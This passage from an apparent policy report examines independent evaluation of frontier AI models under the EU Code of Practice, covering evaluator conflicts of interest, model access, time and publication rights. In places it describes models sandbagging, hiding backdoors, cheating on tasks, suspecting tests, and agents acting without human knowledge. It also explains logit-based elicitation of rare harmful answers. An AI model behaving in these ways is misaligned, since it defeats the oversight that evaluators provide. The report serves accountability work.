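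The provider decides whether to rehire an evaluation firm after seeing its results. For example, a firm that earns 250,000 euros per evaluation from a provider releasing four models a year would lose 3 million euros in revenue if the provider dropped it for three years. A frank report would earn the firm nothing extra except a better reputation. The provider doesn't have to threaten the firm, which can work this out for itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

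The Code gives evaluators some protection, since the provider must justify its choice to the AI Office and evaluators can report what access they had. But an evaluator that hopes to work with the provider again has a reason not to complain.

### Dependence on access

Refusing a fee removes only part of this pressure. METR has gone further than most evaluators in avoiding company money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it had not accepted payment from frontier AI developers for running evaluations, and METR says it is funded mainly by donations. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It could therefore turn down a provider's terms without endangering its budget.

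An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a closed model that is not yet on the market. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models whose parameters anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which normally charge for the tokens their models process. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said that this free use and its work with non-public models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

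METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how relying on providers can affect an evaluation. METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

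Participants could also remove their non-public information, and METR pointed out a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but METR mentions these omissions while explaining how its need for good relations affected its judgement, so an evaluator with guaranteed access might have published more. METR stands by the report's conclusions.

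There is also evidence that an evaluator with this kind of dependence can publish criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic that September, so the criticism did not end the relationship. This is only one case. METR is well known enough that dropping it would attract attention, so a small firm can't count on the same treatment.

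An evaluator may also depend on the provider's employees being willing to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, employees who fear for their jobs may stop telling evaluators where to look, even if the evaluators' formal access stays the same.

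### Fees and other business

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, on the grounds that evaluators should be fairly compensated (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

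A market fee has some advantages over free work. An evaluator that charges for its time doesn't need a philanthropist to cover the cost of each new client, and a provider can't present the fee as a favour. But the evaluator still has the prospect of repeat business from the provider. Apollo Research's published rules don't limit the share of its income that can come from one client.

A large consultancy's other business can create a conflict of interest, and this has already happened. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would bring in evaluators from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and pay for their work directly. Another part of Accenture already helps Anthropic promote its products to companies. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict.

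Besides Accenture, Anthropic names Deloitte and PwC, two of the world's largest auditing firms, among its commercial partners. A provider that wants a large evaluator with auditing experience may therefore find that the obvious candidates already earn money by helping clients use its models.

Anthropic justified paying Accenture by saying the work was important and urgent. It said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

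### Staff and donors

People move between AI companies and evaluators, partly because both need the same skills. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* notes that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. An Argentine news report, El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, says METR's staff also include former Anthropic employees.

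A provider's former employees may be critical of it. Barnes told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and that she left partly because she thought the field needed a neutral testing organisation. Shares can be a more serious problem than loyalty. Koivula and Tlaie, whose 2025 proposal for funding evaluators appears below, point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time afterwards. A former employee could therefore be testing a model whose success would make them richer.

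Some evaluators may also hesitate to offend a company that could later hire them. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. Many evaluators could therefore expect a job offer from a company whose model they have tested.

Donations can create indirect ties too. METR's *Why donate?* says METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As worded, this rule does not cover outside investors in those companies. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly criticised METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. Such links are not evidence that any donor has influenced a finding.

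METR also earns a small part of its income from the AI Office, which it advises on assessing loss of control. No provider controls this income, but if a provider engaged METR to evaluate the same risk, METR would have the same conflict of interest as any other firm that works for both a provider and the AI Office.

### What happened when auditors changed paymasters

These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but don't establish how often people in their position act on it. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system with one in which the factory neither chose nor paid its auditor.

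Under the usual system, factories with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired a private firm to visit three times and measure its pollution. Factories under this system that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. For most factories, this was less than the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

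The experiment included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. According to 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund it, 233 factories entered the new system and the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
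- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements, usually within a few weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a "backcheck" was 20 per cent, but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the backchecks showed that their reports were accurate.

In the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make a false report, a fall of about 80 per cent.

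The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors working in both systems at the same time, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also responded to the more accurate reports by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

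This is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more truthful. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so they could not separate the effect of each. They found some non-experimental evidence that the second-year accuracy payments helped independently.

The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. An agency can check an auditor's figure by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would help a novice to make a weapon. AI evaluators may also have more to lose from a bad reputation than firms selling cut-price audits. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

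Research on credit ratings supports the same conclusion, though it is observational. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator that hopes to test a provider's next five models similarly has future business at stake.

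### The rules for auditing online platforms

The EU has stricter independence rules for auditors under its Digital Services Act. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. These audits check legal compliance rather than what a model can do, but the conflict of interest is much the same.

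| Issue | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act | The AI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The platform pays | No rule on who pays |
| Fees that depend on the result | Prohibited | No express ban |
| Other work for the company | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after the audit | Allowed unless it creates dependence or control |
| Repeat engagements | No more than 10 consecutive years | No limit |
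| Declaration of interests | Required in the audit report | No express requirement |

Article 37 also forbids platforms from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. The auditor must explain anything it could not audit, which makes it harder for a platform to hide restrictions on access.

Adopting these rules for AI evaluators would close some gaps, but perhaps not the one Accenture illustrates. Accenture helps corporate clients install Anthropic's models, which is a service to those clients, so the 12-month ban on related services to the audited company might not apply. If it doesn't, Article 37's general ban on conflicts of interest would have to cover this work.

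A more basic limitation is that under Article 37 the platform still pays the auditor, and no regulator assigns one. The Gujarat reform changed both. Gujarat's ordinary system already had some of the safeguards that Article 37 relies on, sometimes with tighter limits. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. Nearly a third of audits under that system still falsely reported compliance. Rules on qualifications and rotation may therefore achieve little if the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor and nobody checks the results.

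### Remedies and their costs

Having the AI Office assign evaluators would do the most to stop providers from favouring lenient ones. The Office could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each risk and draw one at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest. The provider could then not replace an evaluator over an unfavourable report. But the Code leaves the choice to the provider, so the Office would need providers' agreement or a change in the rules. It would also need staff to maintain the list and settle disputes. A random draw would add little if, for example, only two firms were qualified to test for nuclear risk. A provider under time pressure would also need to know which evaluator had been drawn long before its model was ready.

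Pooled funding addresses evaluators' reliance on fees from the provider. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this would have come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the evaluators.

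Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, with input from companies and civil society. If the contributing companies gained control of the fund's board, they could collectively favour lenient evaluators. Evaluators would also still depend on providers for access unless each provider agreed in advance to admit the evaluator that the fund selected.

The backchecks used in Gujarat are worth adopting even if providers keep choosing their evaluators. A second team could repeat part of an evaluation on the same version of the model, using the first team's records. If each evaluation had a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, a firm that carried out ten evaluations a year would have an 89 per cent chance of being backchecked at least once. Repeating one evaluation in five in full would add 20 per cent to the total work and give another team access to dangerous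 capabilities and trade secrets. Repeating only a sample of the tasks would add less work, but could miss a fault in the evaluation's scope.

Rotating evaluators limits how long a comfortable relationship with a provider can last. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it for evaluators working with a single company. Article 37's ten-year limit would have no effect in this field for years, since METR, one of the best-known evaluators, dates only from 2022. A two-year limit would force changes sooner, but each new firm would have to learn how the provider's models and safeguards work. Providers could instead keep the firm and rotate the person who leads the evaluation, which would preserve more knowledge but leave the firm's commercial incentive in place.

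Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest when people move between evaluators and AI companies. For example, a rule could bar people from testing a former employer's models for a year, and from joining a company for a year after testing its model. The first ban causes little disruption if the person can work on another company's model in the meantime. The second would make recruitment harder for evaluation organisations that already struggle to compete with AI companies for staff. Neither ban covers shares that a former employee still owns, so these organisations also need a rule like Apollo Research's that keeps a company's shareholders from working on evaluations of its models.

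Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public knows about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio answered those questions. An evaluator could also disclose who chose the scope, what share of its income comes from the provider, and what further work it hopes to get. Disclosure lets the AI Office give less weight to the findings of an evaluator with a serious conflict, though it doesn't remove the conflict.

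The think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Fathom, an American policy non-profit, similarly wants governments to license organisations to test AI companies against safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". In 2026, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but it can also keep out newcomers, and it doesn't guarantee reliable audits, since Gujarat's auditors were certified too. A licence is more useful if the licensing body repeats some of the evaluations and withdraws the licence from firms whose results prove unreliable.

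Evaluators may also need protection from retaliation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that, at a workshop, the researcher and auditor Deb Raji named the lack of such protection as one of the barriers facing AI auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. But retaliation would be hard to prove, because a provider can nearly always give another reason for not renewing a contract.

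### The case for close relations

Evaluators who know a provider well have some advantages over those who don't. Barnes argues that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models and built their safeguards. An evaluator who has followed those details through several releases is more likely to notice gaps in these arguments. Providers may also share secrets more readily with evaluators who have kept them before.

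METR's work supports this argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies gave it their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they monitored AI agents. Its critical review of Anthropic's risk report also drew on non-public material, some of it from an earlier review, so an evaluator with no prior relationship with the company might have found less to criticise.

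This is a good argument against short rotation limits and excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company, but it does not justify letting the provider decide after each report whether to keep the evaluator. The Gujarat reform made the existing auditors more truthful by changing how they got their work and their pay.

A provider could apply the same idea under the present Code without waiting for a fund or a regulator. It could give an evaluator a contract for its next four models, with the fee, minimum access and grounds for termination fixed before the first test. The evaluator would then keep its work on the other three models even if its report on the first was unfavourable. The provider would give up some flexibility and might be stuck with a mediocre firm, so the contract should let it end the arrangement for poor work, as judged by someone other than the provider. The pressure would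 return as renewal approached, but the evaluator would have had several releases in which to learn how the models work and report what it found.

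## What access, information and time must evaluators get?

Providers and evaluators can use the Code as a starting point for setting minimum access in a contract. Appendix 3.5 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires providers to give outside evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", and Appendix 3.4 lists what these are. The list applies to every team that evaluates the model, so outside evaluators can expect the same kinds of help as the provider's own staff. It specifies few amounts, so what they get depends largely on how "adequate" and "as appropriate" are interpreted.

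### Access to the model

An ordinary customer sends a prompt and sees the answer, which researchers call black-box access. Appendix 3.4 lists several deeper kinds of access, each of which can reveal something the answer doesn't show.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator sees | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought | The reasoning that the model writes before it answers | Whether a failure comes from inability, refusal or suspicion of a test |
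| Logits | The model's raw score for every possible next token | Dangerous answers that the model gives only rarely |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt | Internal signs of concealment |
| Gradients | How a small change to an input or parameter would alter the output | Weak points that trial and error would miss |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Answers with few or no refusals | Abilities that safety training or filters mask |

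Logits are the simplest example of why this matters. Suppose someone asks a model for help with a poison, and the model gives a score of 9 to the word that begins a refusal and 2 to the word that begins a helpful answer. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The refusal is therefore e^7, or about 1,100, times as likely. If every other word has a negligible probability, an evaluator who sends the prompt 500 times and reads only the answers has a 63 per cent chance of never seeing the helpful opening. An evaluator with the logits can see it in one attempt, then supply that opening and check whether the model continues with anything useful.

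A model's activations may help evaluators detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator can record activations while the model performs as well as it can and again while it follows an instruction to fail. The evaluator then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart and applies it to the real test. The method could miss a model that underperforms without being told to, because its activations may not resemble those of a model following an instruction.

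Chains of thought are easier to use because anyone can read them. If a model writes "this looks like a safety test" before giving a wrong answer, the evaluator has evidence that the error may be deliberate. But the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer, so the absence of suspicious reasoning is only weak evidence of honesty. Evaluators also need the raw text, because a summary could omit a revealing sentence.

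Appendix 3.2 of the Code names fine-tuning as an elicitation technique, but Appendix 3.4 does not list it as a kind of access. The Code requires elicitation to match what attackers could manage. If customers can fine-tune a model, or anyone can download it, an evaluator who can't fine-tune it does not meet that requirement.

### Evidence that deeper access changes results

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, trace the case against relying on black-box tests to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others. Casper's group pointed out that evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, that their choice of inputs introduces bias, and that they may misidentify what caused an output if they don't know how the model works.

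More recent experiments support deeper access, but they used models with downloadable parameters. Charnock and colleagues report that full access to the internals of such models has been the most useful level of access for uncovering harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying this level of access on a closed model.

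The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size for the leading closed models is unknown. It could be larger than in the experiments, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what it can do, or smaller, if the provider's own staff have already found most of what the internals reveal. A provider could measure the effect by training a hidden ability into a model, giving two equally skilled teams different levels of access, and comparing how often they find the ability.

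Charnock and colleagues also consider whether one kind of access can make up for another. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token, let evaluators reach a firm result with fewer runs, which partly makes up for a short schedule. A backdoor, however, is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger may never type it. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws remain very hard to find through prompts alone, even with the full training data. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so a provider that opens up the model's internals for three days gives evaluators less than it seems to.

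### What "adequate" and "as appropriate" mean

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires access adequate to conduct the evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", though the Code's glossary does not define "adequate". Appendix 3 requires rigorous tests, state-of-the-art elicitation and, where the provider relies on safeguards, attacks on those safeguards. In practice, whether access is adequate depends on whether a competent team could meet those standards with it, not on how generous it is by industry norms.

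The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Since "including" introduces a minimum in the Code, access to activations, gradients and the other listed items is compulsory whenever the risk and the evaluation method require it. For example, a test for concealed abilities probably needs activations, while a study of whether a model can change volunteers' opinions would hardly need gradients.

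The word "necessary" lets a cautious provider argue that a black-box test would have been enough. The Code's opening principles make that argument harder to sustain. In them, Samwald and colleagues say that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A black-box test could rule out the risk for a weak model, but rarely for a flagship.

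Charnock and colleagues have turned the definition of "appropriate" into three levels of access, one for each standard that the glossary mentions.

| Level | Access to the model | Matching standard in the Code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, chains of thought, helpful-only version, filters that evaluators can switch off | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
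| 2 | Level 1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | Level 2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | More innovative methods | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues treat Level 1 as the minimum under the Code for frontier models, but warn that following best practice does not guarantee compliance. Level 2 is a better starting point for a new flagship, because Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. A provider cannot dismiss Level 3 as outside the Code either, since Appendix 3.4 explicitly mentions activations and gradients.

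Contracts should list the items to be provided rather than name an access level, because papers define the levels differently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in Level 2 rather than Level 1. A firm that signed up for "Level 1 access" could find that it had agreed to much less than it thought.

The provider initially decides what is appropriate. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep a justification for any practice it relies on to comply with the Code, and show that justification to the AI Office on request.

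### Information about the model

Appendix 3.4 entitles evaluators to the model's specifications, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user input). They are also entitled to relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.

Without the system prompt, evaluators can misread a result. A model may decline to discuss a toxin only because of one line in that prompt, which an attacker with direct access to the model could leave out.

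Evaluators can use training data to see what the model may have learned and where to look. If the provider says that it removed virology papers, for example, evaluators can check whether papers in other languages remain. They can also search the data for their own test questions. A model that has seen the answers during training will score too high on those questions, so its score is a poor measure of whether it could solve new ones. Evaluators don't always need a copy of the data. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled queries, which would let evaluators search it on the provider's machines.

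The provider's past test results help external evaluators find its blind spots and avoid repeating work, but how much they help depends on the detail shared. A provider could confirm only that the evaluators' findings don't conflict with its own, describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Only the transcripts would show that a low score came from a broken tool, or that the provider had tested the model only with its safeguards switched on.

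Evaluators who read the provider's conclusions before designing their tests may copy its assumptions, which is one argument for withholding some of this information at first. To keep their judgement independent, they could plan their tests before reading the provider's internal results and compare findings afterwards.

### Time

Appendix 3.4 requires enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the evaluations, given the risk, the method and how new the method is. Samwald and colleagues offer 20 business days, the appendix's best-known number, only as an example that suits most risks and methods. People often misread it as a requirement, and even Charnock and colleagues describe it as one at one point.

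A shorter period can therefore comply, for instance when a firm reruns an automated test that it built for the provider's previous model. A new method, or a study in which novices spend weeks on laboratory tasks, may need a longer one. But "most" implies that shorter periods are exceptions, so a provider that allows less time needs a reason why its case is unusual. A launch date is not such a reason, because the duty depends on the risk and the method.

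The Code does not say when the 20 days begin. The sensible reading is that they begin when the evaluators have working access to the versions they need. Otherwise, a helpful-only version that arrives on day 15 would leave them five days for the tests that depend on it.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build special tools or rerun failed tests. They can use public benchmarks and basic attacks to find obvious problems. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Evaluators with so little time have to choose what to drop. France's national institute for evaluating AI recommends starting with what is relevant to the decision, according to a summary by UK AISI. For a provider about to release a model, that would mean first running the test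 most likely to stop the release.

Providers often keep improving a model until its release, so evaluators who take 20 days may have tested a version that nobody will use. The provider could freeze the model for the whole period, or the evaluators could repeat a sample of their tasks on the final version. The second option takes less time but requires keeping a few days in reserve.

### Computing power, staff and engineering help

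A generous schedule is of little use without enough computing power. Suppose a firm has 100 hacking tasks, wants ten attempts at each, and allows the model eight hours per attempt. That makes 8,000 hours of running time. If the provider lets the firm run five attempts at once, the tests take 67 days of continuous running. With 50 at once, they take just under a week, so the firm has time to repeat them all if it finds a bug.

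Appendix 3.4 calls for compute budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Evaluators should also get engineering support to find bugs and unwanted model refusals. External evaluators need this help more than the provider's staff because they are new to the provider's systems and can't tell whether an error comes from their own code or the provider's.

The provider must ensure that the evaluation team is large enough, but it may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance of this. The provider therefore does not have to inspect another organisation, but an overstretched firm that wants the work could promise more people than it has.

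### Keeping the provider out of the test data

The ban on providers storing or analysing an evaluator's test data without permission protects later evaluations as well as the current one. A provider that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. It could also predict the findings and prepare a rebuttal, or adjust its safeguards to pass those particular tests.

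*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that work on deeper access has concentrated on the provider's security and often overlooked the evaluator's. The two can conflict because providers normally scan traffic for misuse, and a biological-weapons test looks like misuse. Read literally, the ban on keeping or analysing test traffic without the evaluators' permission even covers a safety filter that analyses each prompt as it arrives, although the evaluators may want to test that filter. Evaluators should allow the filter to run for those tests but not allow the provider to keep the traffic.

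Evaluators can't easily check that a provider has deleted their data, but they can look for signs of a leak. An evaluator could split 400 questions at random into two halves, use one half on this year's model and keep the other half secret. If next year's model scores far better on the used half, those questions have probably reached its training data. With 200 questions in each half, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about ten percentage points.

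### The security case against deep access

Providers have serious reasons for caution. Hurel and colleagues, who write for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, in a project that Google supported. They identify seven kinds of security risk in third-party access:

- theft of the model itself
- theft of enough know-how to rebuild it
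- tampering with the model or its safeguards
- discovery of ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- accounts that stay open after the work has ended

Their clearest example involving outside researchers dates from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its parameters, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They also describe a 2025 case in which attackers stole login tokens from a trusted chatbot supplier and used them to take data from its customers. An evaluator with weak security could give attackers a similar route into an AI company.

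Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily involve evaluations. The LLaMA leak is mainly an argument against handing out copies of a model, and is much less relevant to letting evaluators work on a model that stays on the provider's servers.

Remote access can leak secrets too. A model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, say 8,000. Anyone who collects more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list, a design detail the provider may want to hide. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack.

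Open Philanthropy expects rising security requirements to make access even harder for evaluators to get. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants those assessments to be secure and "fit-for-purpose". This wording gives a company more room to refuse than Appendix 3.5 does.

### What the Code's security rules allow

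The duty to give evaluators adequate access applies "without prejudice to" Appendix 4.4, point (1). This exception only preserves the provider's duty to run background checks. It does not allow the provider to withhold logits from an evaluator who has passed the check. Checks take time, so the provider should start them when the parties sign the contract. Otherwise they will shorten the evaluation.

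A provider might read the duty in Appendix 3.4 to secure deeper access as permission to refuse it. The more natural reading is that the provider should choose a safer way to give the access, and several are available:

- Remote interfaces: evaluators request activations or fine-tune the model through a controlled connection, and the parameters never leave the provider's servers.
- On-site testing: evaluators work at the provider's premises on its machines. This suits the most sensitive documents, but it makes the evaluators' own questions harder to keep private.
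- Secure enclaves: a sealed area of a computer runs the test, so that in principle neither side sees the other's secrets and only the agreed results come out. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require all the parties to be online at the same time.
- Staged access: evaluators begin with prompts and get deeper access only for the tasks that need it, through accounts that expire automatically.

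Staged access fits the Code well because its phrase "as appropriate" already links each kind of access to a purpose. The provider and evaluators need to agree on the stages beforehand. Otherwise, the evaluators may have to negotiate for logits partway through the evaluation, when the provider has a strong incentive to delay.

Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of a model's output so that nobody can smuggle out the parameters, but evaluators need a high rate to finish on time. By rough arithmetic, a provider could lift the limit on text with little risk and supply complete logits only for selected prompts. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the 8,000 hours of hacking attempts produce 50 tokens a second at four bytes each, the total output is about 6 gigabytes, far too little to contain the model. Complete logits, at 100,000 scores per token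 and two bytes per score, would bring the output of the same runs to 288,000 gigabytes.

All this takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that some companies may lack people with the right experience. They suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluators' requests and using shared standards to reduce negotiation.

### How the Code compares with AEF-1

One such standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. Its full name is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Charnock and colleagues quote its basic rule on access: "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Like "adequate", "sufficient" depends on the purpose of the test, so the two documents have nearly the same basic requirement for access.

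AEF-1 is more specific than the Code on two points. It recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can, which the Code implies only through its rules on elicitation. It also recommends telling evaluators about known vulnerabilities where relevant, which lets them spend their time looking for new ones. Appendix 3.4 does not list known vulnerabilities, although a provider must take past failures of its safeguards into account when testing those safeguards.

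Neither AEF-1 nor Appendix 3.5 guarantees an evaluator access to the provider's next model. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not addressing how providers could use the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. Appendix 3.5 has the same gap, because its duties cover only the current evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked evaluators embedded in AI companies to be open about the nature of their access, which would at least let outsiders notice if it shrank after a critical report.

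A provider and an evaluator can use AEF-1 as a checklist when they draft their contract, but a provider that has signed the Code can't use it to justify offering less than Appendix 3.4 requires.

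## What may evaluators publish, and who may test after release?

Even an evaluator with deep access and plenty of time may not be free to publish its findings. Before the model's release, that depends mainly on the evaluator's contract with the provider. After release, Measure 3.5 of the Code limits how long a signatory can hold back the evaluator's findings.

### Reports on unreleased models

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must give the AI Office any available reports from its outside evaluators. It must respect existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". A provider therefore shouldn't publish an evaluator's draft report, or flattering excerpts from it, without the evaluator's permission.

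This protects evaluators from unwanted publication, but it probably gives them no right to publish against their contract. They can only "maintain" control they already have, and a firm that has given the provider the final say over publication has given up some of that control. The firm could reply that a provider's veto leaves it no control at all, and the Code's preference for purposive interpretation supports that argument. But Samwald and colleagues put the phrase in a clause about how much the provider has to hand over, which is an odd place for a right to publish.

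The Code's definition of independence doesn't fill the gap. It protects evaluators' freedom to reach conclusions but doesn't mention publication, so an evaluator could reach its conclusions freely and still be unable to publish them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces illustrative excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors, which show how much control a provider can keep over publication. One excerpt allows assessors to use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of "Non-Public Models", the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

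Whether a model counts as non-public depends on its status on the proposed publication date, so a launch can allow evaluators to publish some results. However, the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. A provider will rarely release a helpful-only version to the public, so results from that version, often the most important ones, could stay confidential after the launch. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then.

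OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR's experience suggests that OpenAI has used this power fairly lightly. In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable parameters, into something dangerous. According to METR (2025), OpenAI asked for one material cut, a passage comparing an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential.

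METR says cutting the passage did not change its conclusions. But the passage concerned METR's request for clear criteria on when a model is dangerous. Of its six most urgent recommendations, this was the only one METR considered just partly addressed. Readers therefore lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded, although nothing in METR's account suggests that the passage would have helped an attacker.

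Lucas Sato of METR has listed other redactions, apparently from METR's report on GPT-5. They included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He says the conclusions and tone stayed the same.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under similar terms. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's report only for confidential material. But METR (2026) warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

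That report also shows how much a provider could mislead readers by controlling the wording, even without changing any data. METR estimated the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured in human working time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published both figures and called neither robust, but a provider with control over the wording could have allowed only one.

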